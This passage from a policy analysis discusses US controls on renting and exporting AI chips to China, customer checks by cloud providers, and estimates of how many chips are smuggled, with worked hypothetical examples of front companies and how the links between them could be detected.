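The bill could close a large gap. Section 744.24 depends on an export or a transfer abroad, so it does not cover chips that have never left the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Larkspur may therefore need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor but not in Texas. American officials can visit a data centre in Texas and serve its owner with a court order, but a model trained there is just as useful to Larkspur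 as one trained in Johor.

A new law giving BIS explicit power over remote access would also make the policy much easier to defend in court. Without one, an operator could argue that BIS reads "transfer" too broadly when it applies the word to a machine that has stayed in the same rack with the same owner.

### Renting as an alternative to smuggling

People who wanted to keep renting legal could argue that it was the least harmful way for Chinese companies to use American chips. A provider can cut off a customer that breaks the rules, which isn't possible once the chips have been smuggled into China. The fees also go to companies that buy American hardware, and Chinese engineers who rent Nvidia's chips have less reason to learn to use Huawei's. On this view, a ban gives up that influence and sends the business to smugglers or Chinese chipmakers.

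The main reply is that the United States restricts chips because of what people can do with them. Renting gave Tencent access to as many as 15,000 of the best chips in a professionally run data centre. To get the same number by smuggling, it would have had to pay a string of middlemen, risk seizures and manage without the manufacturer's support. Even if a ban pushed some customers into smuggling, Chinese developers could still end up with less computing power. A provider can also only cut off a customer it has identified, so renting gives the least influence over customers like Tamarind.

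Smuggling was also widespread while renting was legal. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If that is roughly right, renting was not a complete substitute for owning chips in China. Some buyers probably wanted the chips at home because they couldn't send their data abroad or didn't trust a foreign provider. We can't infer from this what former renters will do, because they are different customers, and most of them chose the lawful route while it existed.

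Early evidence shows that the new rule has disrupted the legal business. According to Nanos and colleagues, some operators that had signed up Chinese customers are reportedly looking for buyers for their Nvidia chips, and lenders have paused financing for such projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. That total includes delayed projects that may still go ahead once the operator has a licence. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models in China and run them abroad, which would fit a limit that restricts training more than use.

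Training in China requires chips there, and the legal supply has shrunk. The day after BIS announced the rental control, Nvidia forecast no further licensed sales to China. Chinese developers lost their two main legal routes to large numbers of Nvidia chips almost at once. That should increase demand for both Huawei's chips and smuggled ones, but nobody has data yet on how the demand will divide.

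China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Cloud companies in Southeast Asia face a more immediate problem because many serve both American and Chinese customers. Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects serving both to become steadily harder until the companies are "forced to make a decision".

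A Chinese developer that already rents 5,000 chips in Johor has an easier illegal option than smuggling. It can end its contract before 17 February and have a new Malaysian company rent the same chips on its behalf. The developer would not need a freight forwarder or false labels, and its engineers could continue the same work. The data centre operator should be very suspicious if it loses a large Chinese customer in January and gains an unknown local one of the same size in February, but it would also need revenue to cover the cost of the 5,000 chips.

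## Customer checks by chip sellers and cloud providers

Chip sellers and cloud companies have to decide how much to ask a new customer, as when an unknown Malaysian company contacts a data-centre operator in Johor. For decades, governments have required banks to run a know-your-customer (KYC) check when someone opens an account, to establish who the customer is, who is behind it and what it wants. Chip sellers and cloud companies also use the term KYC, but US law gives them much less instruction on what to do.

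### The six steps of a check

In the table, Tamarind, still acting for Larkspur, asks the Johor operator for 5,000 H100s.

| Step | What Tamarind can supply truthfully | What it must falsify or conceal | Outside evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Its name, registration number and address | Nothing | A registry entry a few weeks old; an address that hundreds of companies share |
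| Verify the documents | A genuine certificate and the clerk's real passport | Nothing, unless the operator asks for accounts or a lease | The auditor or landlord named in them |
| Find the beneficial owner | The clerk's name as registered shareholder | That she holds the shares for Larkspur's founder | The agency's files; bank records of who paid for the shares |
| Assess the purpose | That it wants to train a language model | Whose model it is | The clients it names; its lack of engineers and revenue |
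| Monitor use | Prompt payment | Who logs in, and whose money pays the rent | Login and payment records |
| Report or refuse | Its previous suppliers' names | Why one of them turned it away | Other suppliers' refusals, if anyone shares them |

Tamarind can pass the first two steps without lying. If an operator stops there, it will have a complete file on the wrong person, as many banks did when researchers tested them.

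The front company first lies at the third step, and a better-organised one could avoid lying even then. If a Malaysian businessman really owned Tamarind and rented chips for Larkspur under a private contract, he could answer every question about ownership truthfully. Most of the people accused in the American front-buyer cases did own their companies. The fourth step therefore matters more than the search for owners, although it is harder to turn into a standard form.

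To check a customer's purpose, a cloud operator can ask where the money comes from. Renting 5,000 H100s at $2 per chip per hour costs about $88 million a year. A company with no revenue can't pay that without a backer, and the backer may well be the real customer. The operator could also ask to speak to the engineers who will run the cluster, which would be hard to arrange for a clerk who runs the company in name only.

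A cloud provider can keep checking a customer after the contract starts, but a chip seller usually can't. Either can refuse a customer, who can then try another supplier. Banks must report suspected money laundering to the authorities, but chip sellers and cloud providers have no similar general duty.

Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told House committees that he put Megaspeed on the company's "no-sell" list after it denied Nvidia access to its Malaysian sites, and that Nvidia did not tell the government (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review*, 2026). Bloomberg later found that Megaspeed had gone on to import another $787 million of Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026). Nvidia's refusal to sell might have achieved more if other suppliers, or BIS, had known about it.

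### BIS's red flags

The export regulations have long included a short know-your-customer (KYC) guide. It lets a seller take a customer's word unless a red flag appears. The seller then has to ask questions, and it must not discourage customers or its own staff from passing on bad news. The guide's red flags include a buyer with little business background, a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of work, an offer to pay cash for an expensive item, a buyer who refuses routine installation and a freight forwarder named as the final destination.

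On 13 May 2025 BIS issued separate guidance on the diversion of advanced chips. Its warning signs include a customer that bought no such chips before October 2022, when the controls began, and a data centre that can't show it has the power, cooling and floor space to run the chips it ordered. BIS advises sellers to look up when a new customer was incorporated, trace its owners to the ultimate parent, get a written statement of who will use the chips and check that the site can run them.

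Several buyers in the prosecuted cases, such as the estate agency Janford, would have matched these signs, but smugglers can also read the list and work around it. They can buy an old company to avoid a recent incorporation date. Megaspeed's registration dated from 2015, so a seller checking only the date would have noticed nothing. A false lease also costs little, as the Super Micro indictment suggests. A contract for 10 megawatts of electricity is much harder to fake, because the power company can confirm it and someone has to pay the bill.

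The guidance isn't a new law, but a seller that ignores a red flag gives prosecutors evidence that it knew about a diversion or avoided knowing. Geraghty (2026) argues in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* that companies must ask questions, verify the answers and refuse suspicious sales. That is right once there is a red flag, but without one or a specific rule, the regulations don't require a seller to investigate what a customer tells it. Whether a seller investigates therefore depends largely on what it treats as a red flag.

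### Nvidia's checks and its critics

On 2 December 2026, a House committee aide told Teter that Megaspeed had no reported revenue when Nvidia reviewed it, and that an apparent shell company had taken it over days earlier. Teter replied that "the diligence process did not find any red flags". This is hard to reconcile with BIS's older list of red flags, which already included customers with little business background. Nvidia could answer that Megaspeed had existed for years under another name, but it was part of a gaming business then.

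*NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) reported in October that US officials had highlighted gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. A New York Times investigation found that the company had repeatedly overlooked signs that its technology was ending up in China, according to Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026). These claims come from press reports, and no court has found that Nvidia broke export law.

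Elizabeth Warren had raised the issue in June in a letter to Nvidia's board (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She contrasted the Justice Department's smuggling cases with Jensen Huang's statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and asked whether the board's audit committee regarded the diversion of billions of dollars of products as a material risk. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the December interviews gave the impression that nobody at Nvidia was in charge of export controls.

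Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned whether Nvidia had knowingly sold to shell companies and said that anyone responsible should be held accountable (Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Treasury Secretary questions whether Nvidia knowingly sold AI GPUs*). Attorney General Todd Blanche, by contrast, said on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence that Nvidia was violating the law, and called the company a "good corporate citizen" (Compliance Week's *Blanche defends Nvidia compliance program, blames third parties for chip diversion*, 2026). Blanche could be right even if Nvidia's checks were poor, because the law requires little of a seller that sees no red flag.

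Teter argued in defence that chips have no built-in tracking, and compared them to Dell laptops and to the Toyota trucks that ended up with the militant group ISIS. The comparison is fair for a chip that passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before anyone switches it on, but weaker for a rack that costs $3 million and can run only in a specially equipped building. Nvidia also has software, Fleet Intelligence, that verifies where a chip is. On 30 November, Nvidia said that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use this software. It covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed's affiliates alone imported, and can't show who is renting a chip.

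Nvidia announced three new posts on the same day: a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice-president for global intelligence and national security. Shortly before, in mid-November, its national security and trade compliance teams had begun reporting to Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, and the board had set up a committee to oversee them (Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance*). Nvidia first planned for the compliance chief to report through a committee, but now says the chief will report to Huang and the board.

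Critics doubt that this gives the compliance chief enough independence. Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, told Reuters that reporting to both is normal and that the important question is who can hire and fire the compliance chief and set their pay. John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, expected the job to be "more ceremonial than substantive", according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026). Independence matters because senior managers can overrule compliance staff, as a co-founder of Super Micro allegedly tried to do.

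### The proposed rule for American cloud companies

The closest the US government has come to requiring KYC checks for rented computing is a proposed rule that it apparently never finished. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 to address hacking by foreigners who rented American servers, launched attacks from them and disappeared. It directed the Commerce Department to make providers identify their foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. BIS combined both requirements in the rule it proposed on 29 January 2024.

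The proposal covered companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. They would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the customer's identity. They would also have had to identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. Providers would have had to make sure that foreign resellers of their services ran the same checks, and to drop any reseller that wouldn't. The proposal would also have let Commerce ban or restrict accounts held by particular foreigners or in particular countries.

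The reports on training runs applied only to very large models. Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s in one data centre. A provider can estimate a customer's total from the rental:

Operations ≈ chips × peak operations per second × seconds × share of the peak achieved

An H100 can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If Tamarind ran 5,000 of them for 90 days at 40% of that rate, it would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a sixth of the threshold. Training DeepSeek's V3 took around 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The reports would therefore not have covered most of the training that Chinese developers were doing when BIS wrote the proposal.

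The identification rules were more useful against a front company. A provider that recorded who paid and which internet addresses the engineers used could have compared those records with Tamarind's story. The ownership question would not have helped, because the clerk would have given her own name.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the legal basis for requiring reports on training runs. The 2021 order remained in force. Commerce took comments on its proposed rule until April 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final one. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers and ask whether they planned to train a very large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

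### Academic proposals

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a narrower scheme shortly before Biden's order. It has four parts:

- The government and industry set a threshold of computing power that captures the most advanced AI development and little else, and adjust it over time.
- Providers follow clear rules on keeping records and reporting high-risk customers.
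- The government builds enough expertise to design, run and enforce the scheme with industry.
- The United States persuades other countries to adopt similar rules.

Egan and Heim argue that the scheme would allow more precise control than existing measures, since a provider can refuse one customer without affecting the rest. A student who rents one chip for a weekend would fall below the threshold and be unaffected. The threshold keeps the cost down, but it gives a large customer a reason to pose as several small ones.

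*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, extends the idea from identifying customers to watching what they do. It proposes four roles for cloud providers: securing their systems and the models on them, keeping records for regulators, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by cutting off customers who break them. In these roles, a cloud company acts as an intermediary for the regulator, as a bank does under anti-money-laundering law.

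A provider could do much of this without reading a customer's data. It already knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because it charges for them. Power use and network traffic can help it distinguish training, which keeps many chips busy together for weeks, from answering users' questions, where activity rises and falls with demand. For Tamarind, this would confirm that someone was training a model, but it would not reveal whose it was.

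### Customer checks as licence conditions

Since 2025, the government has imposed KYC checks mainly through export licences. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the Trump administration has applied many of the AI Diffusion Rule's customer checks country by country or case by case. For example, when it authorised chips for certain Middle Eastern countries, it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

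The January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China similarly requires the applicant to certify the recipient's KYC procedures, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. A seller therefore vouches for checks that its customer will carry out. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains that the restrictions on remote users also cover anyone on a BIS list or subject to BIS end-use controls.

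Nvidia reportedly resisted the know-your-customer (KYC) terms. In February 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company would have to comply with the licence conditions (Tahir 2026, *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms*).

Licence conditions can cover foreign data centres that the 2024 proposal would have missed, and BIS can tailor them to the buyer. But there is no single published standard, so a provider in Johor may not know what checks its competitor in Jakarta has agreed to make. BIS's November 2026 control on large rentals has given far more providers a reason to check their customers, but it does not set out a procedure like the one in the 2024 proposal.

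### One user behind five companies

Suppose that Larkspur gives up on renting 5,000 chips at once and uses five front companies at three unrelated providers instead.

| Front company | Registered in | Provider | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamarind | Malaysia | Johor | 700 |
| Sorrel | Singapore | Johor | 600 |
| Yarrow | Indonesia | Jakarta | 700 |
| Teasel | Delaware | Jakarta | 500 |
| Juniper | Thailand | Osaka | 700 |

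No rental exceeds the limit of about 759 H100s, so even an openly Chinese customer could have rented any one of them without a licence if the site had no other Chinese tenants. But Larkspur's chips add up to a total processing performance of 20.5 million in Johor and 19 million in Jakarta, both well above the 12 million limit, and 11.1 million in Osaka, just below it. The Johor and Jakarta rentals therefore need licences, but neither provider knows that.

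Four signals connect the companies, and a different party holds each one:

| Signal | Companies it joins | Who holds it | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload: the two clusters exchange data constantly | Tamarind and Sorrel | The Johor provider | Strong, because unrelated customers rarely train a model together |
| Staff logins: engineers use the same digital key | Yarrow and Teasel | The Jakarta provider | Strong, unless both hired the same contractor |
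| Shared director | Tamarind and Juniper | The Malaysian and Thai company registries | Weak, because a nominee may serve hundreds of companies |
| Payment: one Hong Kong company funds both | Sorrel and Teasel | Their banks in Singapore and the United States | Fairly strong, unless the payer is a payment service |

Joining five companies takes at least four links, and this example has exactly four. If any one is missing, an investigator finds two separate groups. The Johor and Jakarta providers can each discover that two of their own tenants are working together. The Osaka provider serves only one of the five, Juniper, and has no reason to look further. Anyone can pay for the registry records, but nobody would think to compare Tamarind with Juniper without already suspecting one of them.

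These links show that the companies act together, but not who they act for. Only the payments from Hong Kong suggest a connection to China. The engineers' internet addresses might too, but the engineers could connect through a rented computer in Singapore. The Jakarta provider might reasonably conclude that Yarrow and Teasel were parts of one Indonesian business.

Combining signals also protects honest customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of a provider's 1,000 customers are fronts and that one signal flags 80% of fronts and 2% of honest companies. It would flag four fronts and about 20 honest customers, so only one in six flagged customers would be a front. If the provider also required a second signal, equally accurate and independent of the first, it would flag about three fronts and, on average, less than one honest customer. The gain would be smaller in practice because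 real signals are rarely independent. For example, two subsidiaries of one honest company may share a director, a bank account and an IT department.

The companies that hold this information can't easily share it. American law protects banks that share suspicions of money laundering with each other, but cloud providers have no equivalent protection, and a bank in Singapore can't simply tell a data centre in Johor who funds Sorrel. Providers could report to BIS every tenant that rents more than, say, 300 chips, and BIS could look for shared payers, directors and login keys. The reporting threshold needs to be well below the licensing limit, or customers will split their rentals to avoid both.

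### Objections to customer checks

The most common complaint about customer checks is their cost, and it is a stronger complaint for small customers than for large ones. Renting out 700 H100s at $2 an hour each brings in about $12 million a year, so a $20,000 investigation would cost less than 0.2% of that. The same investigation would make no sense for a customer who spends $100. The 2024 proposal covered foreign customers of every size, including those who only wanted to host a website, so cloud companies had good reason to object. A threshold like Egan and Heim's would address most of this objection.

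Customers may also worry about privacy. A provider that keeps passports and login records becomes a target for theft, and one that studies workloads may learn when a competitor is about to release a model. Heim and his co-authors reply that billing and power data are often enough, which addresses the worry about workloads more than the one about theft. In the five-company example, the most useful signals, such as payments and login keys, were also the more intrusive ones. A provider could delete the records soon after a contract ends, but investigators often need them years later.

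Customer checks can also affect competition. A reseller that names its customers to the company whose chips it rents may lose them to that company, and small providers can't spread the cost of a compliance department over as many sales as Amazon can. Reporting to a regulator instead of a supplier would address the first problem, but the cost to small providers is harder to address. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow would push business towards them. That might help enforcement, because BIS would have fewer providers to watch, but customers would probably pay more.

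A rule for American cloud companies would also miss most of the relevant providers. Indosat and Datasection, which served Chinese customers using chips in Jakarta and Osaka, are not American, and the 2024 proposal would have covered them only if they resold an American company's service. BIS can reach foreign providers that need American chips by making KYC checks a condition of supply. This works for new purchases in Indonesia and the four other countries where most buyers now need a licence. BIS has less influence in Japan, where an ordinary sale may not need a licence, and almost no influence over a provider that uses Chinese chips.

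The most serious objection is that companies will treat the checks as a formality. A provider earns $12 million a year by accepting Tamarind and nothing by refusing it, so it has a reason to collect the documents and investigate no further. Longer forms don't help, because a front company can complete them. Penalties might help if BIS could show that a provider had ignored evidence in its own records.

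Regulators could also test providers with fake customers, as Findley and his colleagues tested company agents. This would show whether the checks work rather than just whether the files are complete. It would be much easier for BIS to do in Texas than in Johor, where it would probably need the Malaysian government's agreement.

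## Estimates of how many chips are diverted

Nobody can directly count the chips that get past these checks, so researchers estimate the number from court cases, trade records and the market inside China. The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips into China with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

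The estimates are in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch bases this unit on a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, so an older A100 counts as about 0.3 H100e and a B200 as about 2.5.

### Adding up known cases

Epoch first listed a dozen cases from 2024 and 2025, using indictments and press investigations. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Some of these chips may never have reached China, and other smugglers were never caught, so Epoch adjusts the total in both directions:

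Smuggled total ≈ known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch ran this as a simulation, drawing random values for each uncertain number many times over. A rough version with middle values shows how it works. Almost nine-tenths of the known total comes from two cases, Super Micro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000). Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of the Megaspeed chips in question. Taking the midpoint for both leaves about 190,000 H100e across all the cases. Epoch's middle assumptions are that reports are 80% accurate and that a quarter of smuggling comes to light:

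190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is largely a guess. Epoch based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). If 10% of smuggling were detected, the rough total would be 1.5 million, and if 80% were detected, it would be 190,000.

The Megaspeed figure is also uncertain. It comes from comparing trade records with installed capacity. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, and Nvidia had catalogued machines with the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could be in China, but they could also be in a warehouse or with another customer. Without the Megaspeed figure, the rough total falls to about 430,000.

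More cases have emerged since Epoch's count, including Earthmade and Keelung. In November 2026 prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. That would be about 7,300 chips if each server held eight. Epoch's estimate of 660,000 already allows for then undetected smuggling, so adding new cases from 2024 and 2025 would count them twice.

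### Counting sellers in China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the best-known earlier estimate. CNAS (2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, but thought it could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch borrowed much of the CNAS method for a second estimate, which starts from the sellers:

Chips per year ≈ number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that go through sellers

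In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have them. Epoch assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The middle values, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch also assumes that 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000 smuggled chips.

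Multiplying the two low values gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million. The method can also count a chip twice if two brokers offer the same stock. Some chips sold in China may leave the country again, because one Shenzhen vendor also sells to Russians and Iranians, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026).

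For 2024 and 2025 together, the seller method gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch blended this with the 530,000 from known cases to get its headline figure. The two methods roughly agree, which is mildly reassuring, but their ranges are so wide that clear disagreement was very unlikely.

### Converting $1 billion into H100e

The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. The investigation also appeared as Ars Technica's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025). Epoch's figures allow a full conversion:

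1. Epoch estimates that $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips, which implies an average Chinese resale price of about $42,000.
2. It assumes that 55% were B200s. That makes 13,200 B200s and 10,800 chips of the H100 generation.
3. Each B200 counts as about 2.53 H100e, so the B200s come to 33,400 H100e.
4. Adding the other 10,800 gives about 44,000 H100e.

The price per chip is the weakest part of this estimate. At an average of $60,000, the same money would have bought fewer than 17,000 chips, or about 31,000 H100e.

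### Trade records

When goods travel from one country to another, both customs offices should record them. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A smuggler has good reason to mislead Malaysian customs but less reason to mislead Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China.

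At Epoch's prices of roughly $18,000 to $25,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion gap would be worth 130,000 to 180,000 H100e. That assumes the whole gap consists of AI servers, which is doubtful. Customs records often differ between countries for innocent reasons. For example, China may record a Malaysian-made server as coming from Malaysia even if it arrived through Singapore, while Malaysia records an export to Singapore.

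Malaysia's import figures are much weaker evidence on their own. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that the country imported $6.45 billion of AI chips and similar processors in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. Imports would surge like this if Malaysia were a transit hub, but also if it were building a lot of data centres. Distinguishing between the two requires finding out how many of the chips are still in the country.

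C4ADS (2026) counted only what it could trace in records, which came to 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million and 56 chips that universities had bought. It says these counts understate the true volume.

### Working back from Chinese models

Researchers could also use the models that Chinese developers train to estimate how many chips they have, though Epoch does not use this method. For example, training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time, which would keep about 1,900 chips busy for two months. This gives only a minimum, since a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. It also doesn't show how the developer got the chips. DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023, and other developers rented chips abroad.

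### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Method | What it covers | Published figure | In H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Model based on known cases and sellers | China, 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 103,000 |
| Financial Times | Contracts, filings and interviews | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | About 44,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Projection from the CNAS estimate | China, 2025 | 312,000 H100e | 312,000 |
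| Epoch | Known cases and seller counts | China, through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 660,000 |
| Juniewicz | Gap between customs records | Malaysia to China, 2024–2025 | $3.2 billion gap | 130,000–180,000 |
| C4ADS | Shipments found in records | Traced shipments only | $13.4 million | 500–700 |

Much of the difference comes from what each estimate covers. The CNAS figure for 2024 and the 2025 figure by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, add up to about 452,000 H100e, well within Epoch's range. Epoch's total is higher mainly because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved newer chips. For 2025, its estimate is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips (280,000 compared with 216,000) but more than 50% higher in computing power. The estimates are not independent, because Epoch and ChinaTalk both built on the CNAS work.

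No comparable estimate covers 2026. The closest is Nanos and colleagues' estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its server and cooling, that is roughly 1.1 million H100s. The total in H100 equivalents would be higher if many of the chips were Blackwells, which do more computation per watt.

### Compared with China's other sources

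Epoch says the known cases alone equal about a quarter of the computing power that China had imported lawfully or made itself, which implies a lawful total of about 1.2 million H100e. If smugglers added 660,000 H100e to that, they supplied about a third of the computing power in China. At the top of Epoch's range, they supplied more than half.

Legal imports look much larger relative to smuggling when measured in chips rather than computing power. China legally received about one million Nvidia chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, roughly six times Epoch's later estimate of the number smuggled that year. But most were deliberately weakened models. The H20 has only about 15% of an H100's peak speed, so a million H20s would equal about 150,000 H100e, close to Epoch's figure of 159,000 for chips smuggled in 2024. This comparison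 somewhat understates the H20's usefulness, because its fast memory makes it better at running models than its peak speed suggests.

Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024. Each is about a third as fast as an H100, so together they equaled around 65,000 H100s. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

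Rented capacity is harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100e of computing power (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), including chips it uses remotely. Subtracting the 1.9 million that Epoch's figures imply for chips inside China would leave 900,000 for rentals. That is little more than a guess, because the two studies' margins of error are larger than the result. The rental market was large enough to supply that amount. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold between 2022 and 2025 were commercially available to rent.

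### The share that used front companies

None of these studies estimates what share of diverted chips went through shell or front companies. Epoch's 82% is the share sold through middlemen in China, who may or may not use shells.

Its list of cases gives a partial answer. Company-1, the alleged pass-through buyer in the Super Micro case, accounts for half of the H100e on the list, and Megaspeed accounts for another 39% if its missing chips went to China. Neither was clearly a shell. Hao Global and Janford, the small American fronts, together account for less than 1%. Smuggling by hand accounts for very little of the total, with one student on the list carrying six chips.

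Large buyers may dominate the list partly because large orders attract attention. Still, someone has to buy the servers before anyone can smuggle them, and a manufacturer won't knowingly ship thousands to an unlicensed Chinese customer. Therefore, most large-scale diversion probably needs a company willing to sign as the buyer.

### Black-market prices

Around December 2025, traders in China sold a server with eight B300 chips for about 4 million yuan ($570,000). The price had more than doubled by June 2026, according to *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (TechNews, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. It reached $2.8 million in early November, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by late November sellers were asking up to $3.4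 million, five or six times the American price.

Older chips also became more expensive. Servers with A100s, a chip from 2020, had tripled in price by June and cost as much as $82,000, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026).

These prices suggest that smuggling became much harder in 2026. Epoch notes that Chinese resale prices in its earlier cases could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If smuggling were still easy, new sellers should have entered the market and brought prices back down. But demand also rose because Chinese companies were losing the option of renting abroad, so prices alone can't show whether fewer servers arrived.

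Evidence on supply is mixed. Citing a South China Morning Post story, 方 (2026) reports in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* that Shenzhen resellers had run out of B300 servers and were steering buyers to H200s, H100s and A100s. But Stan reports that thousands of B300s went on sale after the November rental rule. Both could be true if the B300s on sale were in overseas data centres that had lost their Chinese customers. Rents also point to a shortage inside China. The cost of renting a B300 there rose nearly 10% from mid-November, while in the United States it fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19.

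The highest prices may be asking prices that few people pay. At a rent of $7.19 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server rented out all the time earns about $500,000 a year, so recovering a $3 million price would take about six years, before electricity costs. Anyone paying that price must either expect much higher rents in China or need the server for something other than renting it out.

A high premium also makes it worthwhile to take more risks:

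Share of servers that must arrive to break even = purchase cost ÷ Chinese price

Ignoring freight, bribes and the risk of prison, a smuggler who resells servers at 1.5 times their purchase cost breaks even if two in three get through. At five times the cost, one in five is enough. Stricter enforcement can therefore reduce smuggling and still leave a strong incentive for anyone with a reliable route.

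### Is large-scale smuggling practical?

For much of 2025, Nvidia denied that there was any evidence of chip diversion, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* notes. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and wouldn't fit in a backpack. Nvidia also said that building a data centre from smuggled parts made no technical or economic sense, because the company services and supports only authorised products.

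The denial is no longer credible after Hsu's and Sun's guilty pleas. The weight of a rack isn't much of an obstacle either, because smugglers use freight companies. Epoch's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 chips, or about 58,000 eight-chip servers. That is about 80 servers a day, which would fit in a few lorries.

The argument about support is better, but buyers have found ways around the lack of it. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation across Asia by a hardware review outlet, found middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers and independent repair shops that salvage parts from dead boards. Rack-scale systems are harder to install and maintain than ordinary servers, yet the Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today describes Blackwell equipment installed in a Shanghai data centre. Chinese customers also pay several times the American price for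 machines without a warranty, so they presumably expect them to work.

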